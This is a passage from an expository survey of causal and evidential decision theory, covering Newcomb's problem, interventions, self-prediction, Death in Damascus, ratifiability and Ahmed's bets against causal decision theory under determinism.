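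The arithmetic and the table's payoffs are correct, but the agent influences whether the prediction is right. If the predictor expected her to take one box, she makes the prediction right by taking one box and wrong by taking both. She has this influence even though she cannot change the predictor's long record of success. "The prediction is right" is therefore unsuitable as a state, just as "Jones's car breaks down this year" was when Jones was choosing a car.

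So a causal decision theorist has to judge which facts her act influences before she can apply Lewis's formula, and this judgement already separates the agent from the world. Someone unsure whether to take one box or both can't decide from the formula alone, because it gives either answer depending on what she puts in the columns.

Jeffrey's formula doesn't have this problem. Stern notes in *An Interventionist's Guide to Exotic Choice* that it applies however we divide up the states, and it gives $990,000 and $11,000 for either of these tables. Causal decision theorists can have the same freedom if they put the causal judgement into the probabilities, as Joyce did. The probability that the prediction is right is then q if the agent supposes that she takes one box and 1 − q if she supposes that she takes both. With these probabilities, the second table gives q × 1,000,000 for taking one box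 and q × 1,000,000 + 1,000 for taking both, as before. But to get these probabilities, she had to judge that her choice doesn't affect the prediction itself.

### Influencing and causing

CDT's verdicts depend on what the agent influences, so it matters what "influence" means. The philosopher Brian Hedden argued in 2023 that CDT isn't really about causes, and that a better theory would be called *counterfactual decision theory*. One of his examples, which Gallow discusses, is a person who wants a window broken and doesn't care how. Someone else has just thrown a rock that will break it if she does nothing. If she throws too, her rock will deflect the first one and break the window instead, but throwing takes some effort.

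Suppose an agent wants a window broken, and her throw would cause it to break. If she judged acts by how likely they are to cause good results, she would have a reason to throw. But the window will break even if she doesn't throw, so under every version of CDT, she should not bother. Hedden concluded that CDT must evaluate an act by what would happen if the agent performed it, not by what the act would cause.

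Gallow replies by distinguishing two causal relations. Her throw may be the cause of this particular breakage, which matters for deciding who should pay for the window. But whether she throws makes no difference to whether the window breaks, so she has no influence over that. He argues that CDT was always about influence in this second sense, although its founders sometimes wrote loosely about causing good results.

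Hedden also describes a person who can go for a walk before dinner or sit at home. She likes walking and wants cake for dinner, but the cook has already prepared either cake or jelly. Going for a walk doesn't cause itself, so Hedden suggests that CDT would leave out the value of the walk. Gallow answers that Lewis's formula assigns utilities to the act and the hypothesis together. Suppose a walk followed by cake is worth 4, a walk or cake alone is worth 2, and having neither is worth 0. If cake and jelly are equally likely, walking is worth 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 2 = 3, and staying at home is worth 1.

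Gallow seems right that these two cases don't threaten the theory. The disagreement is largely about its name, since he also argues that all its founders accepted versions with counterfactuals. Lewis and Joyce kept the word "causal" partly so that people with different accounts of causation could share one theory. But Hedden's name for it, "counterfactual decision theory", would also need explaining, because the word "counterfactual" doesn't specify what to hold fixed. A counterfactual decision theorist who used the first reading of "if she had taken one box" would take one box.

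### Is an act an intervention?

Pearl's diagrams suggest a reason for holding the prediction fixed, which is that choosing might really be an intervention. Glymour and Meek, in *Conditioning and Intervening*, argued that much of the debate over Newcomb's problem comes from confusing an event with an action to bring it about. They say the dispute "does not turn on any difference in normative principles" (quoted in Stern's *Decision and Intervention*). Both sides could use Jeffrey's formula, but causal decision theorists believe that an intervention occurs when someone decides, and evidential decision theorists deny this.

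The comparison with experiments makes it attractive to hold the world fixed while the act varies. Schwarz, in *Interventionist decision theory without interventions*, imagines that people who take a certain substance get a disease less often. The substance may help, or they may care more about their health and exercise more. In a controlled trial, the experimenters decide who takes the substance, so taking it is no longer a sign of exercise. If the benefit disappears, the substance wasn't responsible. An agent who wants to know what an act would do for her might reasonably think of herself as running such a trial.

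But an agent's choice usually isn't set from outside, as it is in the trial. The participants in the trial take the substance because an experimenter gave it to them, while the agent in Newcomb's problem chooses because of her own disposition, which the predictor has studied. Suppose that her disposition completely determines her choice, and the predictor makes mistakes only because he can't observe it perfectly. Then nothing outside her disposition could set her choice, so no intervention in the technical sense is possible. Schwarz thinks that she still has a real choice, as a robot would.

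In a variation, random electrical fluctuations in her muscles sometimes make her take one box. The fluctuations do count as interventions, because they are independent of her disposition. But if she evaluates one-boxing by asking what to expect after such a twitch, she is evaluating something she can't decide to do.

These objections do not apply to Hitchcock's earlier advice to pretend that the act is free of causal influence, because the agent need not believe that any intervention takes place. Similarly, an engineer can work out how a bridge would behave without one of its cables while knowing that the cable is there. However, the advice is inconsistent with Glymour and Meek's diagnosis of the dispute. Even if both sides agree that the choice has causes, they still disagree about whether the agent should ignore them, and that is a disagreement about how to choose.

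Another difficulty is that even a genuine intervention can be evidence about something it doesn't influence. In an example Schwarz develops from Stern's work, an agent is 50 per cent confident in each of two hypotheses about the chances. On one, she has a 0.9 chance of intervening and a 0.9 chance of a good outcome. On the other, both chances are 0.1. Intervening and the good outcome are independent on each hypothesis, and her initial credence in the good outcome is 0.5. If she intervenes, her credence in the first hypothesis rises to 0.9, so her credence in the good outcome rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, although she has done nothing to bring it about.

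Stern weights the hypotheses by the agent's present credences, whichever act she is considering. This gives 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5, instead of the misleading 0.82. As Schwarz points out, this is the formula of Lewis and Skyrms with causal models in place of K, and it makes interventions unnecessary. In Newcomb's problem, one model has the million in the box and the other does not. Within either model, taking one box in the ordinary way gives no further evidence about the million. The agent can admit that her choice has causes, so long as she keeps her credence in each model fixed.

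Cutting the arrows into the act can also fail when the agent knows something about the act's effects. Hitchcock (2015), in *Conditioning, intervening, and decision*, extended Glymour and Meek's approach to "exotic" situations with crystal balls and time travellers. Stern describes one where the approach still fails. A burglar will choose one of 1,000 houses at random and break down its door if the door is still standing. A householder's crystal ball shows that her own door will be down tomorrow. The burglar has probably chosen her house if she leaves the door alone, but the chance that he has chosen it is only 1 in 1,000 if she kicks the door down herself.

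Kicking the door would hurt the householder's foot and have no effect on the burglar, so CDT should advise against it. Treating the kick as an intervention doesn't give this advice, because the correlation between the kick and the burglar comes from her already knowing that the door will be down, not from anything that made her kick it. Stern's remedy is to treat the fallen door as the result of an intervention too, which cuts the arrows into it from both the kick and the burglar. She then supposes that the door fell for some unrelated reason, which she has no grounds to believe.

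Papineau accepts that acts are not generally interventions, but he still thinks rational choice depends on causes. His example is a parent deciding whether to send a child to an expensive school. Household wealth affects both the choice of school and the child's exam results, so the results of children at expensive schools overstate the schools' effect.

Suppose half of households are wealthy, and 80 per cent of wealthy households choose an expensive school, compared with 20 per cent of the others. The chances of good results are as follows.

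| | Expensive school | Ordinary school |
|---|---|---|
| Wealthy household | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Other household | 0.6 | 0.5 |

Of all the children at expensive schools, 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 84 per cent get good results. At ordinary schools, the figure is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 56 per cent. The gap is 28 percentage points, but an expensive school raises any given child's chance of good results by only 10. Papineau compares schools within each level of wealth and then averages the differences, which gives the correct figure of 10 points. This method doesn't require the parent to pretend that her wealth had no bearing on her decision.

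Papineau adds that the larger gap is good for predicting how a child at an expensive school will do, but a poor guide to choosing a school, because a rational choice should have a causal effect on the chance of the desired result. A one-boxer would reject this last claim, which Papineau takes for granted. His example doesn't test it, since a parent normally knows how wealthy her household is, and given that knowledge an evidential decision theorist would also conclude that the expensive school is worth 10 percentage points. In Newcomb's problem, the agent may not know which disposition the predictor detected, and her choice may be the best evidence she has.

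## Can an agent's own choice be one of the facts it has beliefs about?

Causal decision theorists calculate with q, the agent's credence that the predictor expected her to take one box. Her value for q depends on c, her credence that she will take one box. If she thinks the predictor is right about 99 per cent of one-boxers and 99 per cent of two-boxers, then

q = 0.99 × c + 0.01 × (1 − c) = 0.01 + 0.98c.

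While she is still deciding, an agent with q = 0.5 must therefore be 50 per cent confident that she will take one box. In Newcomb's problem, CDT recommends the same act at every value of q. In other problems, the best act depends on what the agent expects herself to do, and some philosophers deny that she can have any such expectation.

### Deliberation and prediction

Spohn (1977), in *Where Luce and Krantz Do Really Generalize Savage's Decision Model*, argued that a model of a decision should not contain probabilities for the agent's own acts, even implicitly. His simplest reason is that these probabilities play no role in the choice. Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella considers what each act would lead to and how much she would like the result, then chooses the act she likes best, however improbable that choice was.

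People do sometimes seem to give probabilities for their own choices. Spohn's example is the remark that he is very unlikely to wear his shorts outdoors next winter. He takes this to be about the circumstances he will face. The weather probably won't be warm enough, and probably nobody will offer him 1,000 marks to do it. Once he has to decide whether to put the shorts on, the remark is out of place.

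Spohn's ban also covers credences in events that depend on the act. Suppose the first student's credence in passing is 0.8 if he studies, 0.3 if he doesn't, and 0.55 overall. His credence that he will study must then be (0.55 − 0.3) ÷ (0.8 − 0.3) = 0.5, so Spohn can't rule out this credence without also ruling out the overall credence in passing. The student can still decide, because he needs only the figures 0.8 and 0.3. Likewise, under the ban, an agent in Newcomb's problem can't have a value for q if she treats her choice as evidence about the prediction.

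Isaac Levi summed up this view in the slogan "deliberation crowds out prediction". In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (2007), he defends a weak and a strong version. On the weak version, an agent can't be certain that she will reject an option she is still considering, since she would then no longer regard it as open to her. On the strong version, she can't have any credence about which option she will choose. Levi concludes that Newcomb's problem, as philosophers usually describe it, is not a proper decision problem.

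### Betting on your own act

Spohn and Levi also argue from betting. If someone will pay 2 for a bet that pays 5 when her train is late, her credence that it will be late is at least 0.4. She should also pay 0.2 for a bet that pays 0.5, because the odds are the same.

Now suppose we offer similar bets to the walker with the umbrella. Taking it is worth 5 to her, and leaving it is worth 4. She wins the bet if she leaves it.

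| | No bet | Pays 2 to win 5 | Pays 0.2 to win 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | 5 | 3 | 4.8 |
| Leave the umbrella | 4 | 7 | 4.3 |

If she is offered the larger bet, her best plan is to accept it and leave the umbrella at home, which is worth 7. If she is offered the smaller bet, accepting it would give her at most 4.8, so she should decline it and take the umbrella. She accepts one bet and declines the other at the same odds because each bet only adds a prize to one of her options, so her choices don't reveal a credence.

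Liu and Price give a general version. Suppose an agent can accept or refuse a gamble A, which is worth EU(A) to her. A side bet pays γ if she accepts A and δ if she refuses it. Taking both is worth γ + EU(A), taking only the side bet is worth δ, and taking only A is worth EU(A). She can choose among these without having a credence about whether she will accept A.

In Levi's own, more ambitious betting argument, the walker can bet on *taking* the umbrella, which she prefers anyway, and will win 10 if she does. She can ensure that she wins, so she should be willing to pay any price up to 10. If her credence that she will take the umbrella is the highest price she would pay divided by the prize, it must be 1. But on the weak version of Levi's view, someone certain that she will take her umbrella no longer has the option of leaving it. The same reasoning applies to any act she prefers, so her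 only options would be the best ones, and a theory of rational choice would have nothing to rule out. Levi avoids this result by denying that she has a credence about whether she will take the umbrella.

Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002), replies that she should pay the full price only if she is sure that she will then take the umbrella. He compares her to a motorist behind a slow vehicle who is willing to swerve and accelerate, but should not accelerate if he doubts that he will swerve. Levi answers that "bet and take the umbrella" is itself one of her options, so there is no room for this doubt.

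Levi seems right about the case he describes, but the price the agent would pay then reflects her control over the umbrella, not what she expected to do before we offered the bet. Rabinowicz agrees that an agent has no betting rate for her present act, but concludes that credences can exist where bets can't measure them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares a bet on one's own act to a thermometer that changes the temperature of the liquid it measures.

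Rabinowicz does describe one arrangement that could measure an agent's credence about her own act. She agrees to either buy or sell a bet on the act at a fixed price. The other party decides which, and she has no idea what they will decide. The agreement gives her no motive for either act. If she is cautious and judges the agreement by its worst expected result, she will accept it only when the price matches her credence. With a credence of 0.4 and a prize of 10, she would accept only a price of 4, since at any other price either buying or selling would have a negative expected value. Rabinowicz admits that people are rarely so ignorant of what the other party will demand.

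Levi allows that an agent could have credences about her present act without contradicting herself, but he thinks they would be useless in deliberation. Rabinowicz replies that they might save time, because an agent need not think long about an unattractive option that she is unlikely to choose. He also asks why she should have to give up these credences when she deliberates. Someone who always orders fish on Fridays has good evidence on Thursday about what she will order the next day, and she still has this evidence when she reaches the counter.

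Hájek, in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016), also rejects the betting argument and Levi's argument that principles of choice would have nothing to rule out. Vavova writes in *Deliberation and prediction* that Hájek thinks Levi's view has absurd consequences and conflicts with mainstream commitments in epistemology and decision theory.

### Beliefs that make themselves true

James Joyce replied to Levi in 2002 that an agent needs beliefs about her acts to understand how her decisions produce them. He agreed that "I will probably do this, so I should" is always bad reasoning. But he thought a theory could let her assign probabilities to her acts and still avoid this reasoning, as long as it didn't use an act's probability to calculate that act's value.

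On Joyce's account, deciding involves coming to believe that one has decided. The agent's confidence that she will choose an act rises as the act looks better, and she has decided when she becomes certain. Becoming more confident of something because it looks better would normally be wishful thinking, but here the belief helps to make itself true. If she becomes certain that she has decided to order soup, then she has decided to, and she will normally order it.

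Joyce (2007), in *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?*, used this account to answer Jeffrey, who had come to doubt that Newcomb problems were real decisions. Jeffrey thought the agent had too much evidence about how her act was correlated with the state to see herself as choosing freely. Joyce replied that the agent creates new evidence about her act by deciding, and that this evidence can outweigh the old correlations. Until she decides, her beliefs about the act need not match her earlier evidence. He called this principle *evidential autonomy*. It covers only acts she is now considering and thinks depend entirely on her decision, so she must still forecast her later choices from the evidence.

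Even if an agent's belief about her choice would make itself true, that doesn't explain why she is entitled to ignore earlier evidence against it. Liu and Price imagine a coin with a sentence printed on each face, one stating that the coin landed heads and the other that it landed tails. Whichever sentence lands face up is true, but we can still have evidence beforehand about which one it will be.

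Liu and Price think the philosopher Richard Moran has a better explanation, *transparency*. If someone asks whether you believe it is raining, you think about the weather, not about your state of mind. Similarly, if they ask what you are about to do, you normally answer by considering what would be best. Your past behaviour can help someone else predict your choice, but you reach your answer by making the choice. They therefore find Joyce's principle too weak. He says a deliberating agent *may* ignore the evidence about what she will do, while they think she is no longer trying to work out what she will do by weighing evidence.

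In *A Deliberative Account of Causation*, Fernandes (2016) objects that accounts like Joyce's are open to counterexamples and rely on an unexplained ability to believe at will. She proposes two conditions for deliberating. The agent's beliefs must not settle how she will decide, and her decision must settle what she will do. The first condition is close to Levi's weaker claim. A regular customer who is 90 per cent confident she will order fish could still satisfy it.

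### Is the dispute about words?

Liu and Price argue that Joyce and Levi largely agree. Joyce takes an intention to involve a belief about what one will do. Levi reserves "prediction" for opinions based on ordinary evidence, and Joyce accepts that a deliberating agent need not base her view of what she will do on such evidence.

Liu and Price also point out that the answer depends on what we count as the agent. Suppose a man carries a digital assistant that predicts his choices from his purchases and restaurant bookings. If we count the man and the assistant as a single agent, that agent clearly has credences about its present acts, but the man alone may have none.

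This seems right about whether to call an intention a belief. But a causal decision theorist still has to know what probabilities to use for states correlated with the act, such as the contents of the opaque box. Joyce allows the agent an overall credence in such a state, while on Spohn's view she can't have one. Calling the credence something else wouldn't remove this difference.

Game theorists have often assumed that players can have probabilities for their own acts. Robert Aumann did so in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* (1987). In his model, a state specifies what every player does, and all the players start with the same probabilities for the states. Suppose two drivers approach a crossing with a traffic light. In one state the first driver goes and the second stops, and in the other they do the reverse. If each state has a probability of 0.5, each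 driver initially assigns a probability of 0.5 to their own stopping.

Levi considers shared probabilities of this kind incompatible with deliberation. Rabinowicz thinks much of game theory could do without probabilities for one's own acts, but he doesn't know whether results like Aumann's could.

In Aumann's model, though, a driver doesn't rely on that 0.5 when she acts. By then she knows what she is doing and has updated her beliefs about the other driver accordingly. She then checks whether she would do better by acting differently, with those beliefs held fixed. Her choice is therefore part of the state, but she still compares acts as a causal decision theorist would. In some decisions, no act passes this check.

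### Death in Damascus

Gibbard and Harper took their example from literature. A man in Damascus has an appointment with Death at midnight. He can stay in Damascus or travel to Aleppo. Death has already predicted where he will be, and the man will survive if Death looks for him in the city he did not choose.

Suppose that Death predicts correctly 90 per cent of the time, that survival is worth 10 to the man and that the journey costs him 1. Let p be his credence that he will go to Aleppo. His credence that Death is waiting in Aleppo is then 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.1 + 0.8p, and his credence that Death is in Damascus is 0.9 − 0.8p. The two acts are worth

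- Aleppo: 10 × (0.9 − 0.8p) − 1 = 8 − 8p
- Damascus: 10 × (0.1 + 0.8p) = 1 + 8p.

They are equal when 16p = 7, so at p = 7/16.

| | Sure he will stay (p = 0) | p = 7/16 | Sure he will go (p = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleppo | 8 | 4.5 | 0 |
| Damascus | 1 | 4.5 | 9 |

If the man is sure he will stay, he should go, because Death is probably in Damascus. If he is sure he will go, he should stay. An act is *ratifiable* if it still looks best once the agent is sure she will do it, and neither of his acts is ratifiable.

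Joyce wanted to keep an act's probability out of the calculation of its value. Here that probability enters indirectly, because the man's credence about where Death is depends on p. If he follows Spohn and gives up both credences, he can't use Lewis's formula. EDT avoids this difficulty because it uses only the probability of meeting Death given each act. Aleppo's value is then 10 × 0.1 − 1 = 0 and Damascus's is 10 × 0.1 = 1, so under EDT he should stay.

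Jeffrey introduced ratifiability hoping to make EDT recommend taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. An agent who is sure she will take one box values that act at $990,000, but she would value taking both at $991,000. An agent who is sure she will take both also prefers taking both, so taking both is the only ratifiable act. These comparisons hold the prediction fixed while the act varies, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Joyce argues that the case for ratifiability relies on causal relations. Ratifiability fits more naturally into CDT, but for the man in Damascus it implies only that both his acts are unsatisfactory.

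He might do better to toss a coin. If the journey to Aleppo made him no worse off and Death couldn't predict the toss, a man who had decided to toss would think Death equally likely to be in either city. Going straight to one city would then be no better than tossing, so the decision to toss would be ratifiable. But if the journey reduced the value of going there by 1, tossing a fair coin would be worth 4.5 and staying in Damascus 5, so he would prefer to stay. He would need a coin biased so that his credence that Death was in Aleppo was 0.45, which would make both cities worth 4.5.

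In *Dicing with Death* (2014), the philosopher Arif Ahmed used coins of this kind against CDT. In our example, tossing a fair coin gives the man an even chance of survival, so it is worth 4.5 to him whatever his credence about where Death is. But under CDT, the better of the two cities is always worth at least 4.5, so he never has a reason to pay even a tiny fee to toss the coin. Yet men who toss survive half the time, while men who choose a city themselves survive only a tenth of the time.

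This is a worse problem for CDT than the complaint that two-boxers end up poor. A two-boxer can say she knew when she chose that her act was better than the alternative, whatever the predictor had done. The man in Damascus can say only that one of the two cities was better than tossing. He doesn't know which, and Death is good at predicting his attempts to work it out.

### The psychopath button

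In Damascus, each act looks bad once the man is sure he will do it, and many people have no firm view about what he should do. Andy Egan's *Some Counterexamples to Causal Decision Theory* (2007) describes cases in which he thought the right choice was clear and CDT got it wrong. In one, Paul can press a button that would kill all psychopaths. He would like to live in a world without psychopaths, but he would much rather live with them than die. He thinks he probably isn't a psychopath, but he is quite confident that only a psychopath would press the button.

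Suppose that pressing is worth 10 to Paul if he is not a psychopath and −40 if he is, and that not pressing is worth 0. His credence that he is a psychopath would be 0.9 if he pressed and 0.1 if he did not. If r is his credence that he will press, his overall credence that he is a psychopath is 0.1 + 0.8r. Pressing is then worth

10 − 50 × (0.1 + 0.8r) = 5 − 40r.

If Paul is sure that he won't press, r is 0 and pressing is worth 5, so according to CDT he should press. If he is sure that he will press, pressing is worth −35. Egan thought the verdict in the first case was plainly wrong, because pressing would be strong evidence that the button would kill Paul. In a similar example, an assassin is considering whether to pull the trigger, and pulling it would be evidence that he has a brain lesion that ruins his aim.

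The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that Egan's cases don't count against versions of CDT that require ratifiability. When Paul evaluates pressing, he should consider what it would reveal about him, which makes pressing look terrible. But refraining isn't ratifiable either. If Paul is sure that he won't press, he thinks he is probably safe, and pressing looks better by 5. Ratifiability therefore explains what is wrong with pressing but doesn't justify leaving the button alone. The encyclopedia accepts that what to do when no act is ratifiable is an open problem.

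Ahmed objected to Egan's reasoning too, arguing that if we extend it to certain other problems, every option is irrational. We can see how this might happen in Damascus, where going to either city is evidence that it is the wrong one. If that is enough to make an act irrational, the man has no rational act.

### Deliberating until nothing changes

Skyrms and the philosopher Ellery Eells treated deliberation as a process instead of a single calculation. The man in Damascus works out what the two acts are worth and becomes more inclined towards the better one. This changes his credence about what he will do, and so about where Death is, and he then calculates again.

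Suppose he starts out sure that he will stay, and at each step raises p by 1/32 for each unit by which Aleppo is better. Aleppo is better by 7 at first, so p rises from 0 to about 0.22. Aleppo is then better by 3.5, and p rises to about 0.33. Aleppo's advantage halves at each step, and p approaches 7/16. If he changed his mind faster, he might never settle. With a step of 1/8 for each unit, p would jump from 0 to 0.875, then back to 0, and keep alternating.

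Rabinowicz sees a reason to allow credences about one's present act in the fact that they help explain this kind of wavering. Liu and Price think Ramsey could also accept them here. After each step, the man has a partly formed intention, which is evidence about what he will do. He can use this evidence at the next step without predicting the decision he is making at that moment.

At p = 7/16, both acts are worth 4.5 and he has no reason to adjust his credence further. But he still has to be in one city or the other at midnight. Frank Arntzenius (2008) and Joyce (2012) argued that in some problems rational deliberation ends with probabilities for the options instead of a single choice. They agreed that the agent may regret whichever option follows, but only Arntzenius thought that this regret counts against the option's rationality. Ahmed and the philosopher Ralph Wedgwood disagreed with both,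 arguing that deliberation should settle on an option.

Their objection is particularly strong in Paul's case. When r is 1/8, his credence that he is a psychopath is 0.2, so pressing and not pressing are both worth 0 to him. If he then presses, he will be 90 per cent confident that he is about to die, and he will wish he had not pressed. Joyce can reply that Paul made the best use of the information he had while deliberating. But pressing gives him further information, which he could have foreseen. Someone who shares Egan's view of the case will want a theory on which Paul should not press, even though the two acts have the same expected utility at the end of his deliberation.

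### Degrees of ratifiability

Gallow (2020) and David Barnett (2022) proposed measuring how far each act is from being ratifiable. In a choice between A and B, A's score is its value minus B's, supposing the agent is sure she will do A. B's score is its value minus A's, supposing she is sure she will do B. They say she should choose the act with the higher score.

| | Value if she is sure of it | Value of the other act then | Score |
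|---|---|---|---|
| Go to Aleppo | 0 | 9 | −9 |
| Stay in Damascus | 1 | 8 | −7 |
| Press the button | −35 | 0 | −35 |
| Do not press | 0 | 5 | −5 |
| Take one box | 990,000 | 991,000 | −1,000 |
| Take both boxes | 11,000 | 10,000 | +1,000 |

Under the proposal, the man should stay in Damascus, Paul should not press the button, and an agent should still take both boxes. The scores also don't depend on p or r, so an agent can use them without first predicting what she will do. For each act, she needs only the credences she would have if she were sure she would do it.

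The philosopher Jack Spencer objected in 2023 that the proposal can forbid an act that the agent is going to do and has better prospects than any alternative. Suppose she can take one of two boxes, which a perfect predictor has already filled. If it expected her to take the left box, it put 10 in that box and 9 in the right one. If it expected her to take the right box, it put 5 in that box and nothing in the left one. Taking the left box scores 10 − 9 = 1 and taking the right box scores 5 − 0 = 5, so under the proposal she should take the right box. But an agent who takes the left box gets 10, which is more than the 9 she could have got from the right box and twice the 5 that people who take the right box get.

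Both acts are ratifiable in Spencer's kind of case, so we could use the scores only when no act is ratifiable. We would then have no way to choose between two ratifiable acts, and there may be a more general problem. Gallow argued in 2024 that a theory that removes instability must reject the sure-thing principle. In the same year, Rhys Borchert and Spencer argued that solutions to instability are hard to reconcile with taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. If they are right, a causal decision theorist who wants to give Paul definite advice may have to weaken the dominance argument for taking both boxes.

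## What if the laws of nature and the past already settle the choice?

In Damascus, the man could at least suppose that either journey was possible. Some philosophers would deny that both were possible because they accept *determinism*, the view that the laws of nature and the complete state of the world at one time together settle everything that happens at other times. Many of them also believe that people choose freely, since a person's own deliberation may be part of what settles her choice.

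An agent influences neither the past nor the laws of nature, so a causal decision theorist wants to hold both fixed while comparing acts. But if the past and the laws settle that the agent will lower her hand, no possible world combines that past, those laws and a raised hand. To consider raising it, she has to imagine a different past or different laws.

Lewis avoided this difficulty by assuming that every option is compatible with every dependency hypothesis. Solomon, in *Causal decision theory's predetermination problem*, examines what happens without that assumption. A case in which the past and the laws settle that I lower my hand, and I raise it anyway, has no sensible utility because it could not happen. Yet the reasoning that supports two-boxing gives this case a probability above zero, so the expected utility calculation includes a term whose utility is undefined.

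### Betting on the past

Arif Ahmed turned this difficulty into a bet in *Causal Decision Theory is false*. Suzie, a determinist who thinks she chooses freely, must take one of two bets on P, the proposition that the past was such as to cause her to take Bet 2 now.

| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | wins $10 | loses $1 |
| Bet 2 | wins $1 | loses $10 |

If Suzie's credence in P is p, Bet 1 is worth 10p − (1 − p) = 11p − 1, and Bet 2 is worth p − 10(1 − p) = 11p − 10. Bet 1 is worth $9 more whatever p is, so CDT recommends it. But if Suzie takes Bet 1, the past caused her to take it, so P is false and she loses $1. If she takes Bet 2, P is true and she wins $1. She knows this in advance. A bookmaker who repeated the offer could take as much money as he liked from anyone who followed CDT.

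The payoffs have the structure of Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor. The agent starts from a loss of $10. If P is true, the agent gets $11 more, which corresponds to Newcomb's million, and taking Bet 1 adds $9, which corresponds to the extra thousand. A two-boxer could therefore defend Bet 1 in the same way as taking both boxes. But everyone Ahmed tried the case on, in seminars and in pubs, preferred Bet 2, and the causal decision theorists among them insisted that CDT didn't really recommend Bet 1. This informal poll suggests that some two-boxers are less comfortable with their reasoning when the laws of nature replace the predictor.

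Under CDT, Suzie can't exclude the impossible outcomes, winning $10 and losing $10, from her decision. If she could, only a loss of $1 and a gain of $1 would remain, and one could deny that CDT recommends Bet 1. But she thinks P may be true and that her act has no influence on it, so she must use the same credence in P when she considers Bet 1, which gives weight to the impossible $10 win.

Suzie could instead claim that her act does influence P. On a theory Price has defended, causes are essentially things we can use to bring about their effects, and Suzie can make P true by taking Bet 2. The draft's objection is that every human action would then influence all of its own causes, however long ago they occurred, and that such a relation is no longer causation.

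Some bets of this kind remain even if determinism is false. Suppose the laws make some fact Q about the distant past 20 per cent likely given a first act and 80 per cent likely given a second. The first act pays $3 if Q is true and loses $1 otherwise, while the second pays $1 if Q is true and loses $3 otherwise. CDT recommends the first, although people who take it lose 20 cents on average and people who take the second gain 20 cents. This version is less damaging to CDT because either act is possible whether or not Q is true, so a two-boxer can treat it like an ordinary Newcomb problem with a fallible predictor.

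### Small miracles

To apply Stalnaker's version of CDT, Suzie has to know what would have been true if she had taken the other bet. Lewis proposed in 1979 that the nearest worlds in which she acts differently match the actual past until shortly before the act. Then a *small miracle* occurs, a breach of the actual laws just big enough to produce the different act. Afterwards, events follow the actual laws again.

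Suppose that Nixon doesn't press the button on his washing machine. On Lewis's account, in the nearest worlds where he does press it, a neuron in his brain might fire that didn't fire in ours, and an hour later his clothes are clean. Lewis calls such an event a miracle because it breaks the laws of our world. It doesn't break the laws of the world where it happens, because on his view a law has no exceptions in its own world. This account keeps the past independent of present acts, as a two-boxer needs when she says that the prediction would have been the same if she had taken only one box.

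Ahmed worded P to exploit the fact that Lewis holds the distant past fixed. Suzie takes Bet 1 by raising her hand and Bet 2 by lowering it. P is the proposition that the state of the world on Christmas Day, 10 million BC, together with the *actual* laws, settles that she now lowers her hand. The word "actual" means that P refers to our laws even when we consider a world with a miracle in it, so whether P is true in a world depends only on that world's state on that day. The nearest worlds all match on that day, so P has the same truth value whichever bet she considers.

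Suzie wins $10 only in a world where the past and our laws required her to lower her hand and she raised it anyway. That world contains a miracle, so we can label the columns by whether our laws hold.

| | The laws hold | A miracle occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | loses $1 | wins $10 |
| Bet 2 | wins $1 | loses $10 |

Bet 1 is thus a bet against the laws of nature, and Suzie is certain that the laws will hold.

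### Betting on the laws

In the abstract of *Causal Decision Theory: A Counterexample* (2013), Ahmed claims to have found a case in which CDT violates the principles that motivated it. Elga's *Confession of a causal decision theorist* (2021) presents the case with some details changed. An agent is confident that a deterministic theory, L, correctly states the laws. She can endorse L by raising her hand or deny it by keeping her hand down. She only wants to be right, so a true answer is worth 1 and a false answer 0.

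Suppose her credence in L is 0.9, and she thinks she is equally likely to endorse L or deny it, whether or not it is true. Her answer has no influence on the laws, so it seems obvious that she should endorse L, which gives her a 90 per cent chance of being right. But the result is different if she evaluates her options by Lewis's nearest worlds.

| | Credence | Value if she endorsed L | Value if she denied L |
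|---|---|---|---|
| L is true and she will endorse it | 0.45 | 1 | 1 |
| L is true and she will deny it | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |
| L is false | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |

In the first row, the past and L settle that she endorses L. If she had denied it instead, a miracle would have occurred, so L would have been false and her denial correct. In the second row, endorsing L would have required a miracle, so it would have been a mistake. Endorsing L is therefore worth 0.45 and denying it 0.55. The difference always equals her credence that L is false, whatever she expects to do.

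CDT with small miracles therefore advises her to deny a theory she is 90 per cent confident is true. Schwarz (2014) observes in *Decision-making under determinism* that she would then be signalling something she confidently believes to be false. Ahmed seems right that this violates CDT's own principles. Under those principles, she should give L a probability of 0.9 whichever answer she is considering, so endorsing L is worth 0.9 and denying it 0.1.

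### Keeping the laws and changing the past

The philosophers Cian Dorr and Jeremy Goodman reject small miracles. On their account, the nearest worlds obey the actual laws perfectly and differ from ours, perhaps only slightly, throughout the past. The agent then endorses L, and Suzie takes Bet 2, because P would have been false if she had raised her hand.

Kment's *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* raises a parallel problem for this account. His proposition is that the *actual* state of the world yesterday at noon, together with the laws, settles that the agent doesn't raise her arm. Unlike P, which refers to the actual laws and lets the past vary from world to world, it refers to the actual past and lets the laws vary. If the laws stay the same whatever she does, the truth value of Kment's proposition does too. With Ahmed's payoffs, Bet 1 is again ahead by $9, but everyone who takes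 it loses $1.

Elga proved that this kind of difficulty affects a very wide class of theories. He calls a theory *suppositional* if it values an act by averaging over possibilities, weighting each by the agent's credence in it on the supposition that she does the act. This covers EDT and the standard versions of CDT. He pairs the bet on L with a second problem, where H is the proposition that the state of the world at the start of 1900, together with L, determines that she raises her hand. She receives a large prize M if H is true, and a small bonus T if she keeps her hand down. By the usual argument for two-boxing, she should keep it down, since she has no influence on H.

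Let Up be her credences supposing she raises her hand, and Down her credences supposing she keeps it down. Getting both problems right by a causal decision theorist's standards requires the following.

- She should endorse L, so Up(L) > Down(not-L).
- She should keep her hand down in the second problem, so M × Up(H) < M × Down(H) + T. This must hold however small T is compared with M, so Up(H) ≤ Down(H).

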